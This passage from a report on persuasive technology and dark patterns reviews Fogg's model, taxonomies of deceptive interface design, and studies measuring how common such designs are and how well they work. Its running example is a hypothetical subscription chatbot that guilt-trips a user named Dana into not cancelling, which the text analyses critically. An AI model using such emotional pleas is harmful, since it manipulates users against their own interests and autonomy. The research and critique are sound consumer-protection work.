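A designer can use the same model to prevent behaviour. Dana wants to cancel, and her monthly bill prompts her to do it. The buried link reduces her ability to cancel, and the chatbot's plea lowers her motivation by appealing to her fear of rejecting someone. The model does not include whether she has good reason to cancel, so in the model, both a sound argument and a guilt trip are simply ways to change her motivation.

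Fogg says the model applies to all behaviour in all cultures. It is a useful checklist, but its equation has no units, and it is hard to test without an independent measure of each part. If someone fails to act, a designer can always conclude that one of the three parts was too low.

Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa (2009) developed persuasive systems design to be closer to a method for building software. Hamari, Koivisto and Pakkanen summarise it in *Do Persuasive Technologies Persuade?*, a chapter of the conference volume *Persuasive Technology* (Spagnolli, Chittaro and Gamberini, 2014). A clinic using the method to get patients to walk more would start with the intent, deciding whether to form a new habit or to alter or reinforce an existing one. It would then consider the event, meaning who will use the system, in what setting and on what device. Next it would choose a strategy, which covers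 the message and how to deliver it.

The clinic would select features only after this, drawing on four groups. Some features, such as a step counter, support the main task. Others support the dialogue between system and user. *Moderated Online Social Therapy* lists praise, rewards, reminders, similarity, liking and social role among these. A third group makes the system seem credible, and the fourth uses social influence, for instance by letting patients compare their progress.

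Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa define a persuasive system as one that works without coercion or deception. This excludes the worst designs, so Fogg's installer, which misleads people about registration, would no longer count as persuasive technology. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* quotes a later definition by Kampik and colleagues that includes systems acting against their users' interests. That definition is better for studying misuse, because software that deceives people still influences them.

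### Whether the systems worked

Hamari and his co-authors also reviewed 95 studies of persuasive technologies. Of these, 52 (54.7%) reported fully positive results and 36 (37.9%) reported that some of the elements they tested had worked. The other seven (7.4%) reported negative results, no effect or no results either way.

These figures probably make the technology look better than it was. Among the 87 studies that clearly stated their sample size, the median was 26 people. Some experiments had no control group, and most were so short that the novelty of the system may have affected the results. Hamari and colleagues also warn that journals and conferences may be less likely to publish failures. A count of positive studies also does not show how large the effects were.

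Nearly half of the studies (45) concerned health or exercise, and 25 of those were fully positive. Only six concerned commerce or marketing, and two of those were fully positive. Hamari and colleagues observe that designers mostly used persuasive technology for things people already wanted to do but found difficult. The review therefore offers little evidence about whether software can get people to act against their wishes, as Dana's app tries to do.

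Researchers had not been very active watchdogs either. Only 11 of the 95 studies measured or discussed negative effects on users, such as peer pressure, threats to personal autonomy, or guilt about neglecting the behaviour the system encouraged.

### The attention economy

Companies took up these ideas much faster than researchers tested them. In 2007 Fogg taught a Stanford course in which students built Facebook apps that attracted millions of users within weeks. His former students include Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram. Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), a guide for product designers, drew on Fogg's model to describe a cycle of trigger, action, unpredictable reward and investment that brings people back to a product. Eyal advised designers to ask whether they would use the product themselves and whether it improves users' lives. The first question resembles the golden rule, and the second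 adds a test of outcomes.

Some of the best-known critics came from inside the industry. Tristan Harris, another of Fogg's former students, became a design ethicist at Google. In 2013 he circulated a presentation there urging colleagues to respect users' attention. In a 2016 essay, he wrote that people keep checking their smartphones for unpredictable rewards, and he compared the phones to slot machines, which Fogg had put at the top of his table in 1998.

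Harris and James Williams, who had worked on advertising at Google before studying philosophy at Oxford, campaigned against what critics call the attention economy. Many online services are free and earn money by selling advertisers access to their users, so they have a reason to keep people looking at the screen as long as possible. Williams argued that debates about technology had focused on privacy and surveillance and neglected attention. In *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), he warned that distraction can keep people from finishing a task, from living by their longer-term goals and, at worst, from working out what those goals should be. The last of these harms comes close to manipulation in the sense of weakening a person's capacity to reason.

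This criticism applies to products that the 1999 principles might allow. An endless video feed can be accurate, keep users' data private and please its own designers. But time spent is poor evidence of harm, because someone may watch for two hours and be glad she did. The critics' case is stronger when people say they want to stop and the design makes stopping harder. Companies could test this on millions of their own users, but had little commercial reason to publish the results.

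### Fogg's warning

Fogg defends himself by saying he warned policymakers early, and cites his 2006 testimony to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The agenda of the FTC's *Public Hearings on Protecting Consumers in the Next Tech-ade* (2006) lists it as a video presentation on 7 November, during a session on computing power.

In the FTC transcript (2006), Fogg said that people could now build machines that can autonomously change what others think and do. He worried that people trust websites that look good, and that players absorb false ideas about cause and effect from video games.

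Fogg's most original warning was about "persuasion profiling". People differ in what persuades them, and Fogg said he was vulnerable to challenges and to anything that gets measured. He expected websites to record which strategies worked on each visitor, use them again and perhaps sell the record like a credit report. A car salesman might buy a customer's profile before she arrived, and a political campaign's website might adapt its approach to each voter. Fogg also pointed out that software can persuade people in the middle of other activities without any clear marker, whereas viewers can recognise a television commercial.

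Others at the session had talked mostly about privacy. Fogg told them, more than a decade before Williams's book, "The next layer is about vulnerability." The session had run out of time when he said this, and the invited discussant talked about data storage in her closing remarks.

Fogg's record supports part of his defence. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and organisations, reproduces his lab's list of its work on ethics. The list includes a 1999 conference panel, a chapter in his 2002 book and a half-day event at Stanford. Fogg also says that his research moved from persuasive technology towards human behaviour, especially health habits, in 2009.

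Fogg continued to teach companies how to change behaviour, and now divides his time about equally between Stanford and industry. His lab's stated mission is to teach "good people" how behaviour works so that they can improve health and happiness. This depends on choosing the right students, or on their staying good when an employer rewards them for something else. In 1998 he had argued that education would help the public recognise persuasive tactics, but the same lessons are at least as useful to people who design those tactics. People outside captology did much of the watchdog work he had called for, including the designer Harry Brignull, who began publishing a list of deceptive designs in 2010.

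## Naming deceptive interface designs, 2010 to 2024

In *Dark Patterns*, Brignull (2010) proposed the name "dark patterns" for interface designs carefully built, with a good understanding of psychology, to trick users. Designers already used "antipattern" for poor designs that come from laziness or mistakes. Harry Brignull, a user experience designer in Brighton, was preparing a conference talk in July 2010 and asked the readers of his blog for examples of dark patterns.

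Brignull's own examples included airlines that add insurance to a customer's basket without asking, and mailing lists that make people log in with a long-forgotten password before they can unsubscribe. He also gave an offline example, supermarkets that sell goods in bundles of different sizes so that shoppers can't compare prices. He left out scams, which he thought were clumsy and easy to spot. He was interested in the tricks of otherwise respectable companies.

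### A list for naming and shaming

Brignull opened the website Dark Patterns (darkpatterns.org) in August 2010. In *Dark Patterns* (2011), an article for web designers in A List Apart, he wrote that the site's goal was "naming and shaming" deceptive interfaces and the companies behind them. Its main page carried the slogan "Embarrass organisations into stopping the use of Dark Patterns". He also wanted a code of ethics for designers. According to Engadget's *'Dark Patterns' gives name and definition to scammy web design practices* (2010), designers could use the code to confront pushy bosses, and users could use it to confront big brands.

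By 2018 the list included twelve types of dark pattern. A "roach motel" is easy to get into and hard to get out of, like a subscription with a hidden cancel link. "Confirmshaming" makes people feel guilty for declining an offer. "Privacy Zuckering", named after Facebook's founder, gets people to share more about themselves than they meant to.

The shaming had at least one success. Some people who tried to buy a single audiobook from Audible unknowingly signed up for a monthly membership. After a contributor complained on the site, Audible replied there within days and changed its checkout. Brignull called this a great example of what a grass-roots site could do. But Audible was a well-known brand with a reputation to protect, and other companies may care less.

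The list was less useful for research. Brignull admits in *Types of deceptive pattern* that he chose the names to be memorable and never made a rigorous classification. He now works as an expert witness, and in Deceptive Patterns' *Introducing the Mathur et al. taxonomy* he says he prefers the taxonomy from *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019). Mathur and colleagues derived it from designs they found on shopping websites.

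### Three early taxonomies

A few months before Brignull's post, two researchers at the US Military Academy published a more systematic list. *Malicious Interface Design* (Conti and Sobiesk, 2010) treated the subject as a security problem in which the attacker targets the person rather than the computer. The two researchers studied websites, software and everyday devices for a year, sent 22 students to look for more examples, and asked roughly 75 people at a hacker conference what was missing.

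"Malicious Interface Design: Exploiting the User" (2010) sorts such designs into eleven categories. Its example of "manipulating navigation" is a firewall company's website where the free version was far harder to find than the paid one. Its "shock" category includes seizure-inducing graphics that someone posted on the Epilepsy Foundation's forums. Most later definitions of dark patterns would exclude this attack because no company gains from it.

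Conti and Sobiesk also suggested that designers aim just below a user's "tolerance threshold", the level of frustration at which she gives up and tries a competitor, and that designers can use more aggressive techniques as people get used to existing ones. This is plausible, but their surveys only measured how much frustration people expected and would put up with, which can't show whether designs actually escalate.

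In 2016 Bösch and colleagues described seven patterns that undermine privacy. One is "bad defaults", such as a settings page with public sharing already switched on for new users. Another is the "immortal account", which its owner can't delete. The list also went beyond interface design by including the "shadow user profile", a record that a company keeps about someone who never signed up. That person may have no screen to see.

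In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018) sorted examples that people had posted on Twitter into five strategies. They described dark patterns as cases where value for shareholders replaces value for users. Several of the illustrations below come from Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, and the others from Brignull's 2011 article.

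- Nagging interrupts people repeatedly with something other than what they are trying to do. Instacart's app kept beeping delivery workers' phones until they accepted lower-paying jobs.
- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be. Visitors to HuffPost could accept tracking by clicking "OK", but to refuse it they had to start at "Manage Options" and go through seven screens.
- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information. Until mid-2010, hotels.com left some taxes and guest charges until the end of the checkout.
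- Interface interference favours some actions over others through the way the screen presents them. Brignull shows a form with two checkboxes about marketing, where only the first label contains a double negative. People who tick both boxes give some permission, and so do people who tick neither.
- Forced action makes people do something extra to get what they came for. A website might refuse to create an account unless the user also agrees to marketing emails.

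These strategies are broad enough to apply outside shopping and privacy, and most later lists adopted them. But people can post only designs they have noticed, so the collection probably underrepresents those that work unnoticed.

### Six attributes and four grounds for objecting

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer wanted to know what these designs had in common. They reviewed 20 academic papers and four legal or regulatory documents, and found 19 different definitions. Eight of these did not address the designer's role, and ten mentioned neither a benefit to the company nor a harm to the user.

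Some papers also contradicted themselves. Gray, Kou and colleagues defined dark patterns as deceptive but included nagging, which an app can do without deceiving anyone. Brignull called dark patterns tricks, but someone who clicks "No thanks, I prefer paying full price" can see what the company is doing. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer concluded that no single definition would work. They compared dark patterns to members of a family, who resemble one another though no one feature is common to them all.

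They described the resemblances with six attributes, five of which come from the 2019 study of shopping websites.

| Attribute | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Puts unequal burdens on the available choices | A prominent "accept" button, with "refuse" several clicks away |
| Covert | Hides how it influences people | An unattractive third option that makes another option look better |
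| Deceptive | Causes false beliefs through false or misleading statements or omissions | A countdown that starts again when it reaches zero |
| Information hiding | Obscures or delays information people need | A purchase that turns out to be a recurring subscription |
| Restrictive | Removes choices people should have | A subscription that customers can't cancel online |
| Disparate treatment | Disadvantages one group of users | A game in which people pay to skip challenges |

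Asymmetric, covert and restrictive designs, and those that treat groups unequally (disparate treatment), change the choices people have. Deceptive and information-hiding designs change what people know about those choices. Disparate treatment, which the 2021 paper added, seems the loosest of the six, because it also covers airlines letting passengers pay to skip a queue, which few people would call a dark pattern.

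The attributes only describe a design. To explain what is wrong with it, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer propose four separate grounds, which they call normative lenses: individual welfare, collective welfare, regulatory objectives and individual autonomy. The two lists can be used together on one of their examples, the clothing company Savage X Fenty, which let customers join its membership scheme online but made them telephone to cancel.

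This design is restrictive, because customers could not cancel online, and asymmetric, because leaving took more effort than joining. It also hides information if the company did not mention the phone call before customers joined. It is not necessarily deceptive, since the company could state the rule truthfully, and it is hardly covert, because customers who have to call know what is making it hard to cancel.

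The individual welfare objection is that customers lose money for every month they put off the call to cancel, and then lose time making it. Privacy is also part of individual welfare, though it is not the main problem here. To measure the loss, a researcher needs to know what customers would have wanted, but preferences vary between people and change over time. A member who put off the call and was later glad she had stayed may have lost nothing.

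Collective welfare concerns everyone else. If customers can't easily leave, better competitors find it harder to attract them. Honest companies may suffer too, once people become suspicious of all subscriptions. These harms can exist even when the user is content. A player may happily invite all her friends to a game in return for a reward, but her friends still get the spam. Deciding how to weigh such harms against the benefits of a design is difficult.

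A regulator would check whether the phone-only rule conflicts with the aims of a particular law. This is usually the easiest criterion to measure, because the law may supply a test that researchers can apply to a screen. But it depends on the law being a good one, and Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer accept that it doesn't explain why lost money or privacy matters.

The objection from autonomy is that the company makes it harder for customers to act on a decision that is theirs. This applies even to the member who was later glad she had stayed, because it does not depend on whether she gained or lost overall. But the objection has its own measurement problem. If a design is wrong because it changes what people choose, a researcher needs another design to compare it with, and no design is completely neutral.

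The attributes also apply fairly well to Dana's chatbot. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer count confirmshaming as asymmetric because guilt makes one choice harder than the other. The chatbot's plea has the same effect, even if Dana can cancel by typing one sentence. The plea is also deceptive if it makes her believe the software will be lonely. An investigator can reach both conclusions even though there is no button or menu to inspect.

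### Merging the lists

By 2022 regulators had begun publishing their own lists, often with new names for patterns that researchers had already described. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024) tried to bring the lists together in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*. An ontology here is an organised set of concepts and the relations between them.

"An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge" (2024) combined ten sources. Five came from designers and academics: Brignull's list, separate taxonomies by Bösch, Gray and Mathur with their colleagues, and one by the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz. The other five came from the FTC, the UK Competition and Markets Authority, the European Commission, the European Data Protection Board, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

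They copied out every pattern word for word, 245 at first and 262 after two of the sources changed, and traced where each had first appeared. This often took some guesswork, because regulators had not always cited the lists they borrowed from. Then they grouped patterns with similar definitions on a virtual whiteboard, and found that they needed a level between the general strategies and the specific designs. The result has three levels:

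- The 5 high-level patterns are general strategies, such as obstruction. Their definitions state what the design does and how this limits people's choices.
- The 25 meso-level patterns are particular ways of carrying out a strategy. Each definition names something users expect and what happens instead. The roach motel is here, under obstruction, because people expect to be able to leave as easily as they joined.
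- The 35 low-level patterns describe what appears on the screen, in enough detail that a person or a program could probably detect it. Under the roach motel are the immortal account and the "dead end", a name taken from the European Data Protection Board.

The total is 65 patterns, although the abstract gives 64. Four of the five strategies from 2018 are still at the top level. Nagging became a kind of forced action, one level down, and was replaced by "social engineering", which includes claims that a product is scarce or popular. Twelve of the original 245 entries did not fit. Four were neutral features of any interface, and the other eight were general strategies from Bösch and colleagues that no later list had adopted.

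Gray, Santos and colleagues point out that the names of patterns have largely stabilised, with nearly all of the 2018 strategies appearing in later lists. This agreement shows that people have adopted a common vocabulary, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the categories are the right ones, because the sources are not independent. The later lists borrowed from the earlier ones, and the team chose academic taxonomies partly because regulators had already used some of the patterns in them. Gray was also the lead author of both the 2018 taxonomy and the ontology.

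The researchers asked an online community of more than 100 specialists to comment on draft definitions, and over ten responded, mostly with approval. A stricter test would be to check whether several people classify the same screens alike.

The middle-level categories also suit chatbots better than the lowest-level ones. A guilt-inducing plea fits easily into a middle-level category such as "emotional or sensory manipulation". The lowest-level definitions are harder to apply because they rely on what a design looks like or when it appears, and Dana's chatbot can word the same appeal in many ways. Researchers have since made separate lists for chatbots.

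### Disputes over the term

Some critics think the term "dark pattern" covers too much. It now includes fake countdowns, repetitive tasks in games and videos that play automatically, which have little in common. Comparing dark patterns to a family explains how one term can cover them all, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a new design belongs. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes a test instead of another list: a design is dark if it violates what users expect and benefits the provider at their expense. A shopper expects her basket to contain only what she put there, so a design that secretly adds insurance is dark. The test is simple and useful, but expectations can change. If every company made cancelling difficult, customers would come to expect it, and the test would no longer classify the practice as dark even though it was no better.

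Another objection is that dark patterns are ordinary marketing. One reader of Brignull's 2011 article commented that the techniques looked like any other sales method, and that web designers who avoided them were giving up sales. Critics of the research make similar arguments, and some add that customers can punish a bad company by leaving it.

Brignull had partly answered this in the article itself, arguing that competition does little to stop a site from adding a few dollars to a $20 purchase, because most customers won't notice or won't think it worth starting again elsewhere. Online sellers also differ from shops in what they can learn about their customers. The legal scholar Ryan Calo argues that an online seller can work out which techniques succeed with each customer, much as Fogg warned the FTC in 2006. A practice also isn't acceptable just because it is common offline, as Brignull's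 supermarket example implied.

The objection succeeds against the vaguest definitions, since every shop window steers people towards something that benefits the shop. To show that a design is worse than a shop window, a critic has to name a harm and provide evidence for it, which is what the four grounds are for. Even then, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer concede that individual welfare alone is little help in deciding which marketing to tolerate.

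The word "dark" is also controversial. *Theorizing Deception* (2024) argues for dropping it because it equates darkness with badness, although people also use "dark" for skin colour, and because it is less accurate than "deceptive". Brignull himself moved his site to deceptive.design in 2022. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, lists the term as potentially problematic.

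Gray, Santos and colleagues kept "dark patterns" because laws and earlier research use it, and because no other term covers deceptive, manipulative and coercive designs together. They have a point about scope, since nagging and phone-only cancellation can be honest, and calling them deceptive is then inaccurate. But this does not address the complaint about race. A neutral word with the same scope would solve both problems, but researchers have not agreed on one. *Bridge Over Troubled Water* (2026), by Eßmeyer, Gunawan and colleagues, including Gray, avoids the choice by using "DP".

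### Intent, and patterns nobody planned

The early schemes were based on the assumption that someone meant to trick the user. Conti and Sobiesk considered this intent the key difference between a malicious interface and a usable one, and Brignull wrote on his main page that dark patterns "are not mistakes". Bösch and colleagues also described systems that exploit people's privacy on purpose. However, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer do not count intent as part of the definition by Bösch and colleagues, though they do count it as part of the 2018 definition by Gray, Kou and colleagues.

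Their own six attributes, by contrast, describe only the design, so an investigator can apply them without knowing what the designer intended. The 2024 ontology defines dark patterns by their effect on people's ability to make informed choices, "regardless of the designer's intent".

Brignull had already suggested that companies might create dark patterns without intending to. Many companies use A/B tests to pick whichever version of a page produces more sales or sign-ups. In his 2011 article, he warned that tricks tend to win these tests, so careless testing may be pushing the web towards dark patterns. He added that some businesses adopt one by mistake and are then unwilling to give up the income. In *A paraphrased transcript of my talk at SMX Munich 2013* (2013), he says that dark patterns are often attempts to increase sales that went wrong in an unhealthy workplace.

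Fogg's definition of persuasive technology requires intent, but the 2024 definition of dark patterns does not. A cancellation page that became confusing through years of automated testing may not count as persuasive technology, but it can still be a dark pattern. Dark patterns are therefore not simply the harmful part of what captology studies.

Dropping intent from the definition makes investigations easier, because outsiders can photograph a page but can rarely prove why a company built it. But it also largely removes Brignull's original distinction between dark patterns and antipatterns, so a small charity with an incompetent web designer could have a dark pattern on its donation page. It seems reasonable to accept this and judge blame separately, using Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's rule that designers are responsible for harm they could reasonably have predicted.

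A framework Google published in 2025 still takes intent into account. It compares what the user was trying to achieve with what the company was trying to influence through its design, then considers the mechanism and its impact. Google has an interest in which designs count as dark patterns, having settled claims by several US states that it used them to obtain location data.

In *The Dark Patterns Knowledge Stack*, an essay for the 2026 CHI conference, Gray (2026) proposes shifting attention from the designer and the individual screen to several layers examined together, including the interface, users' characteristics and intentions, and the wider social and technical setting. Gray also argues that important business metrics keep manipulative practices going. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) quote the essay's claim that dark patterns can emerge from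 the "interplay of platform business models, user goals, interface architectures, and human limitations".

Suppose Dana wants to cancel a monthly subscription, but the interface buries the link and she has limited patience after work. The company judges its managers by how many subscribers they keep. If a regulator makes them move the link to the front page, they still have the same reason to keep Dana, and they may next find in tests that a chatbot that pleads with customers to stay reduces cancellations.

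This approach explains why companies often replace one dark pattern with another, and it applies easily to software whose replies nobody wrote in advance. It also makes responsibility harder to assign, because almost everything about a company can contribute to a pattern. Gray illustrates the approach with two case studies, too few to show that investigators would agree on which layer mattered most. To use it on Dana's app, investigators would need the company's retention targets and test results as well as screenshots.

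## Counting dark patterns and measuring their effect, 2019 to 2022

The early lists came largely from designs that people had noticed and reported, so they gave little idea how common dark patterns were or how often they changed what people did. From 2019, researchers began inspecting large numbers of websites and apps to estimate how common the designs were, and randomly showing people different versions of the same screen to measure how the designs affected their behavior.

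### Crawling shopping websites

*Dark Patterns at Scale*, the 2019 study behind the taxonomy Brignull prefers, was also the first large count of dark patterns. Mathur and colleagues built a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically. They started with 361,102 popular websites, used a commercial classification service to pick out the shops, and kept the 19,455 in English. The crawler found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 of these sites. On each page it tried to choose a size or colour, put the product in the basket and go to the checkout, where it stopped without paying. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout from 66.

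The crawler divided every page it visited into segments, roughly the smallest visible blocks that contained text, such as a button or a line about delivery. It also captured text that appeared later, including pop-ups and running timers. In total, it collected about 13 million segments. Many differed only in a number, so the researchers replaced all numbers with a placeholder and removed the duplicates, which left about 1.3 million.

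An algorithm then grouped segments with similar wording. For example, "No thanks, I like paying full price" and "No thanks, I hate saving money" would probably end up close together because they share several words. The grouping produced 10,277 clusters, few enough for a person to read.

One researcher went through all the clusters and kept 1,768 that might contain dark patterns. Two researchers then examined the same sample of 200, checking screenshots and visiting the sites. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences with the rest of the team, and one researcher labelled the remaining clusters.

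"Dark Patterns at Scale" (2019) found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, or 11.1% of those checked, and popular sites were more likely to have them. Three types made up almost three-quarters of these: 632 messages about low stock, 393 countdown timers and 313 notices about what other shoppers were doing. Only 31 were hard-to-cancel subscriptions, and seven sites added products to the basket without the shopper's consent.

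Mathur and colleagues also checked whether some of these messages were true. Their crawler returned every four hours for five days, and they called a timer deceptive if it restarted with the same offer or if the offer remained available after it ran out. Of the 393 timers, 157 (40%) were deceptive. The researchers also read the code behind the activity notices and found 29 that were false or misleading, some of which took their figures from a random number generator. They could show that 17 of the low-stock messages were false, nearly all because the number shown fell on a fixed schedule. The study found 234 deceptive patterns on 183 sites, and these three types of message account for 203 of them.

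Some shops had bought ready-made dark patterns. The researchers identified 22 outside companies and plugins that supplied activity notices, and one of them advertised its fake orders on a page called "Fake it till you make it".

Mathur and colleagues describe 11.1% as a lower bound. Their crawler analysed only text, so it mostly missed designs that depend on colour or size, and it did not cover what happens after a purchase. But the figure is a lower bound only if everything counted is a dark pattern. A true low-stock message can be useful to a shopper, and the study did not establish how many of the other 615 low-stock messages were true. Few people would defend the deceptive patterns, but those appeared on only 183 sites, 1.6% of the total.

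### Inspecting apps

Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020), in *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, inspected 240 free Android apps, 30 from each of eight categories. They argued that screenshots miss tricks that appear only when someone uses the software, such as a download button that opens an advertisement. One of two researchers therefore used each app for ten minutes and recorded the screen. The researcher created an account, opened the settings, and shopped as far as the checkout if the app sold anything.

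The two researchers then watched the recordings together because they had found that even experts overlook dark patterns. They used the five strategies from the 2018 taxonomy by Gray and colleagues and counted a repeated design only once per app. This took 120 hours. They found 1,787 dark patterns, an average of 7.4 per app, and only 12 apps had none.

The paper correctly reports that 95% of apps had at least one dark pattern, but two of its other figures are wrong. According to the abstract, popular apps average at least seven different *types* of deceptive design, but in the results they average seven instances belonging to 4.3 types. The paper also reports that almost 10% of apps had two dark patterns or fewer, but the 33 apps it counts are 14% of the sample.

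The two studies used different counting rules, which explain much of the gap between 11% of shops and 95% of apps. Di Geronimo and colleagues classified a design as dark whenever it seemed to benefit the app more than the user. They counted location requests with a more prominent "accept" button, and offers to unlock a feature by watching an advertisement. The most common designs were interruptions, prominent buttons and options switched on by default, most of which the crawler's text analysis would have missed. The two studies therefore can't show that apps are worse than shops.

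The European Commission published a similar figure in *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (Lupiáñez-Villanueva, Boluda and colleagues, 2022). Part of the study was a mystery shopping exercise, in which researchers pose as ordinary customers. The Commission reported that 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers had at least one dark pattern. Hidden information and misleadingly prominent options were the most common, followed by preselection, nagging, difficult cancellation and forced registration.

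When nearly every site has at least one dark pattern, the result does little to separate bad sites from tolerable ones, because a site with one nagging pop-up counts the same as a site that customers can't leave. Checking for fewer kinds of dark pattern gives a lower figure. EU consumer authorities looked for only three categories in the apps of 102 websites and found them in 27, EUbusiness reported.

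### Testing whether they work

Companies' wide use of dark patterns suggests that the patterns work. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a presentation by Strahilevitz (2022) to California's privacy regulator, described two experiments in which he and Jamie Luguri tested whether they do. The participants resembled the US adult online population in age, race, gender, region and education.

In the first experiment, participants spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy. The software then pretended to calculate a score and told them all that they were unusually concerned about privacy. It said the researchers had worked out who they were and had signed them up for a data protection plan, which would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. Participants could accept or decline the plan.

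The control group made this choice on a neutral screen. The mild group chose between "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Anyone who picked "Other options" then had to select "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history" to refuse. The aggressive group saw the same two screens, and those who still refused had to get through three more with ten-second countdowns. Finally, they had to confirm their refusal, and choosing "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

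| | Neutral | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Difference from neutral | | 15 points | 31 points |
| Ratio to neutral | | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Accepted, if quitting counts as declining | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Difference from neutral | | 14 points | 26 points |
| Ratio to neutral | | 2.3 | 3.4 |

The lower half of the table is the fairer comparison because the 11.1% of people in the aggressive group who abandoned the survey avoided the plan just as surely as those who declined it. Even on that comparison, about 26 of every 37 acceptances in the group were due to the design, assuming it put off nobody who would have accepted on the neutral screen.

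About 6% of participants expressed anger in each of the neutral and mild groups, compared with 13% in the aggressive group. Strahilevitz therefore considers mild dark patterns the most insidious. The result fits Conti and Sobiesk's suggestion that designers aim just below the level of frustration at which people leave. It also weakens the argument that customers will punish companies for these designs, since people who are not annoyed have little reason to go elsewhere.

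The first experiment combined several tricks, so it could not show which of them mattered. The second, with 3,777 participants, separated their effects by showing each person a random combination of zero to three dark patterns. This was close to Fogg's advice to vary one feature at a time. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, obstruction and trick questions were especially effective.

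The hidden information version showed the price in small grey type at the bottom of the page. People who saw this version were in a better mood afterwards than the control group. The obstruction version again put the option to refuse behind "Other options", sometimes followed by two screens with 15-second timers. The trick question asked whether people would "prefer not to decline" the plan, so they had to answer "no" to refuse. A third (33.4%) answered "yes", and only half of those knew they had accepted anything.

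Dark patterns also had the largest effect on the people with the least education. Among participants with no more than a high school diploma, acceptance of the plan rose by 10.6 points, from 7.2% on the neutral screen to 17.8% with dark patterns. Among those with a university degree, it rose by 4.2 points, from 17.8% to 22%. The evidence from the first experiment was weaker. After the researchers allowed for income and other characteristics, education made a difference among participants shown mild dark patterns but not among those shown aggressive ones.

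Price had little effect on acceptance. At $8.99 a month 19.8% accepted, compared with 17.3% at $38.99, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the first month was free, and 73.7% of participants thought they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. People who expect to pay nothing have little reason to care about the price, so Strahilevitz's conclusion that the effects of dark patterns "swamp" those of price is too strong.

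Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the designs changed people's choices. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary shopping, because the participants believed the company already had their details. A customer who has to find her card and type in the number has another chance to reconsider.

### Cookie banners

Cookie banners were well suited to studying the prevalence and effect of dark patterns together, because European law sets conditions for valid consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) turned the EU's data protection law into three tests that a program could apply. Consent had to come from a clear action such as clicking a button, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance.

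In September 2019 they examined 680 websites, drawn from the 10,000 most popular in the UK, that used one of the five leading suppliers of consent pop-ups. Half (50.1%) had no "reject all" button, 56.2% had boxes ticked in advance, and 32.5% treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the page as consent. Only 80 sites (11.8%) passed all three tests. The true rate of compliance was probably lower, because they did not check other legal requirements, such as whether the information was specific enough.

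Of those 80 sites, 73 used the same supplier, QuantCast. This supports Nouwens and colleagues' suggestion that regulators could achieve more by dealing with a few suppliers than by pursuing thousands of websites.

In the experiment, 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the pages they visited. Each person saw eight designs four times each during normal browsing, so the researchers could compare each person's answers across designs. Moving "reject all" off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. People answered the same way whether or not the pop-up blocked the page, but they ignored the non-blocking version almost four times as often.

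The extra click works because few people look past the first page. Participants stayed on it in 93.1% of cases, and they consented to a specific selection of purposes or companies in only 1.3%.

The study's 40 participants, mostly young and university-educated, were too few to show how the wider public behaves. The researchers had also dropped eight others who said taking part had affected their answers. But a later field experiment with a similar browser extension, by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), supported the main result. In their preliminary results, hiding the options behind another click was the most effective dark pattern, and purely visual tricks had smaller effects. They also found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time when there was no dark pattern.

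### Whether noticing helps

The evidence suggests that people can't always resist the dark patterns they notice, so teaching them what to look for may not be enough.

Many people don't notice dark patterns. Di Geronimo and colleagues showed 589 people 30-second videos of apps, two with a dark pattern and one without. When the researchers asked whether the apps with dark patterns contained a malicious design, viewers said no 55% of the time and were unsure 20% of the time. When the researchers later showed the dark pattern to those who had suspected something, only 24% said it was the one they had spotted. People did worst with a shopping app that added insurance to the order. Only 14% flagged it, though this was the trick that would have cost them money directly.

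*I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 406 people about their awareness of dark patterns. A companion paper, *All in one stroke?* (2021), summarises the results. Respondents knew that websites tried to manipulate them, and many, especially those who had grown up with the internet, could recognise examples. But general awareness did not correlate with how likely they were to be influenced. ACM (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "being aware does not equip users with the ability to oppose such influence".

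The title quotes a participant whose remark, if right, contradicts the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. However, the survey relied on people's own estimates of how easily they were influenced. Those who recognised more of the designs thought themselves less susceptible, which might reflect real resistance or overconfidence like that of Fogg and Nass's flattered players. A firmer test would teach a randomly chosen group about a dark pattern and then record whether they still fell for it.

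Participants in the Luguri and Strahilevitz experiment rated how free they felt to refuse on a seven-point scale. The average fell from 6.2 in the neutral control group to 4.7 in the aggressive group, so people did sense the pressure. But the worse mood in the aggressive group came entirely from those who declined. People who accepted felt no worse than the control group, perhaps because they were content with the plan or had not noticed how they came to choose it.

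### What the methods assume

The figures in these studies depend on four assumptions: all users see the same fixed screen, researchers have a unit they can count, a neutral version exists for comparison, and software can record the user's choice.

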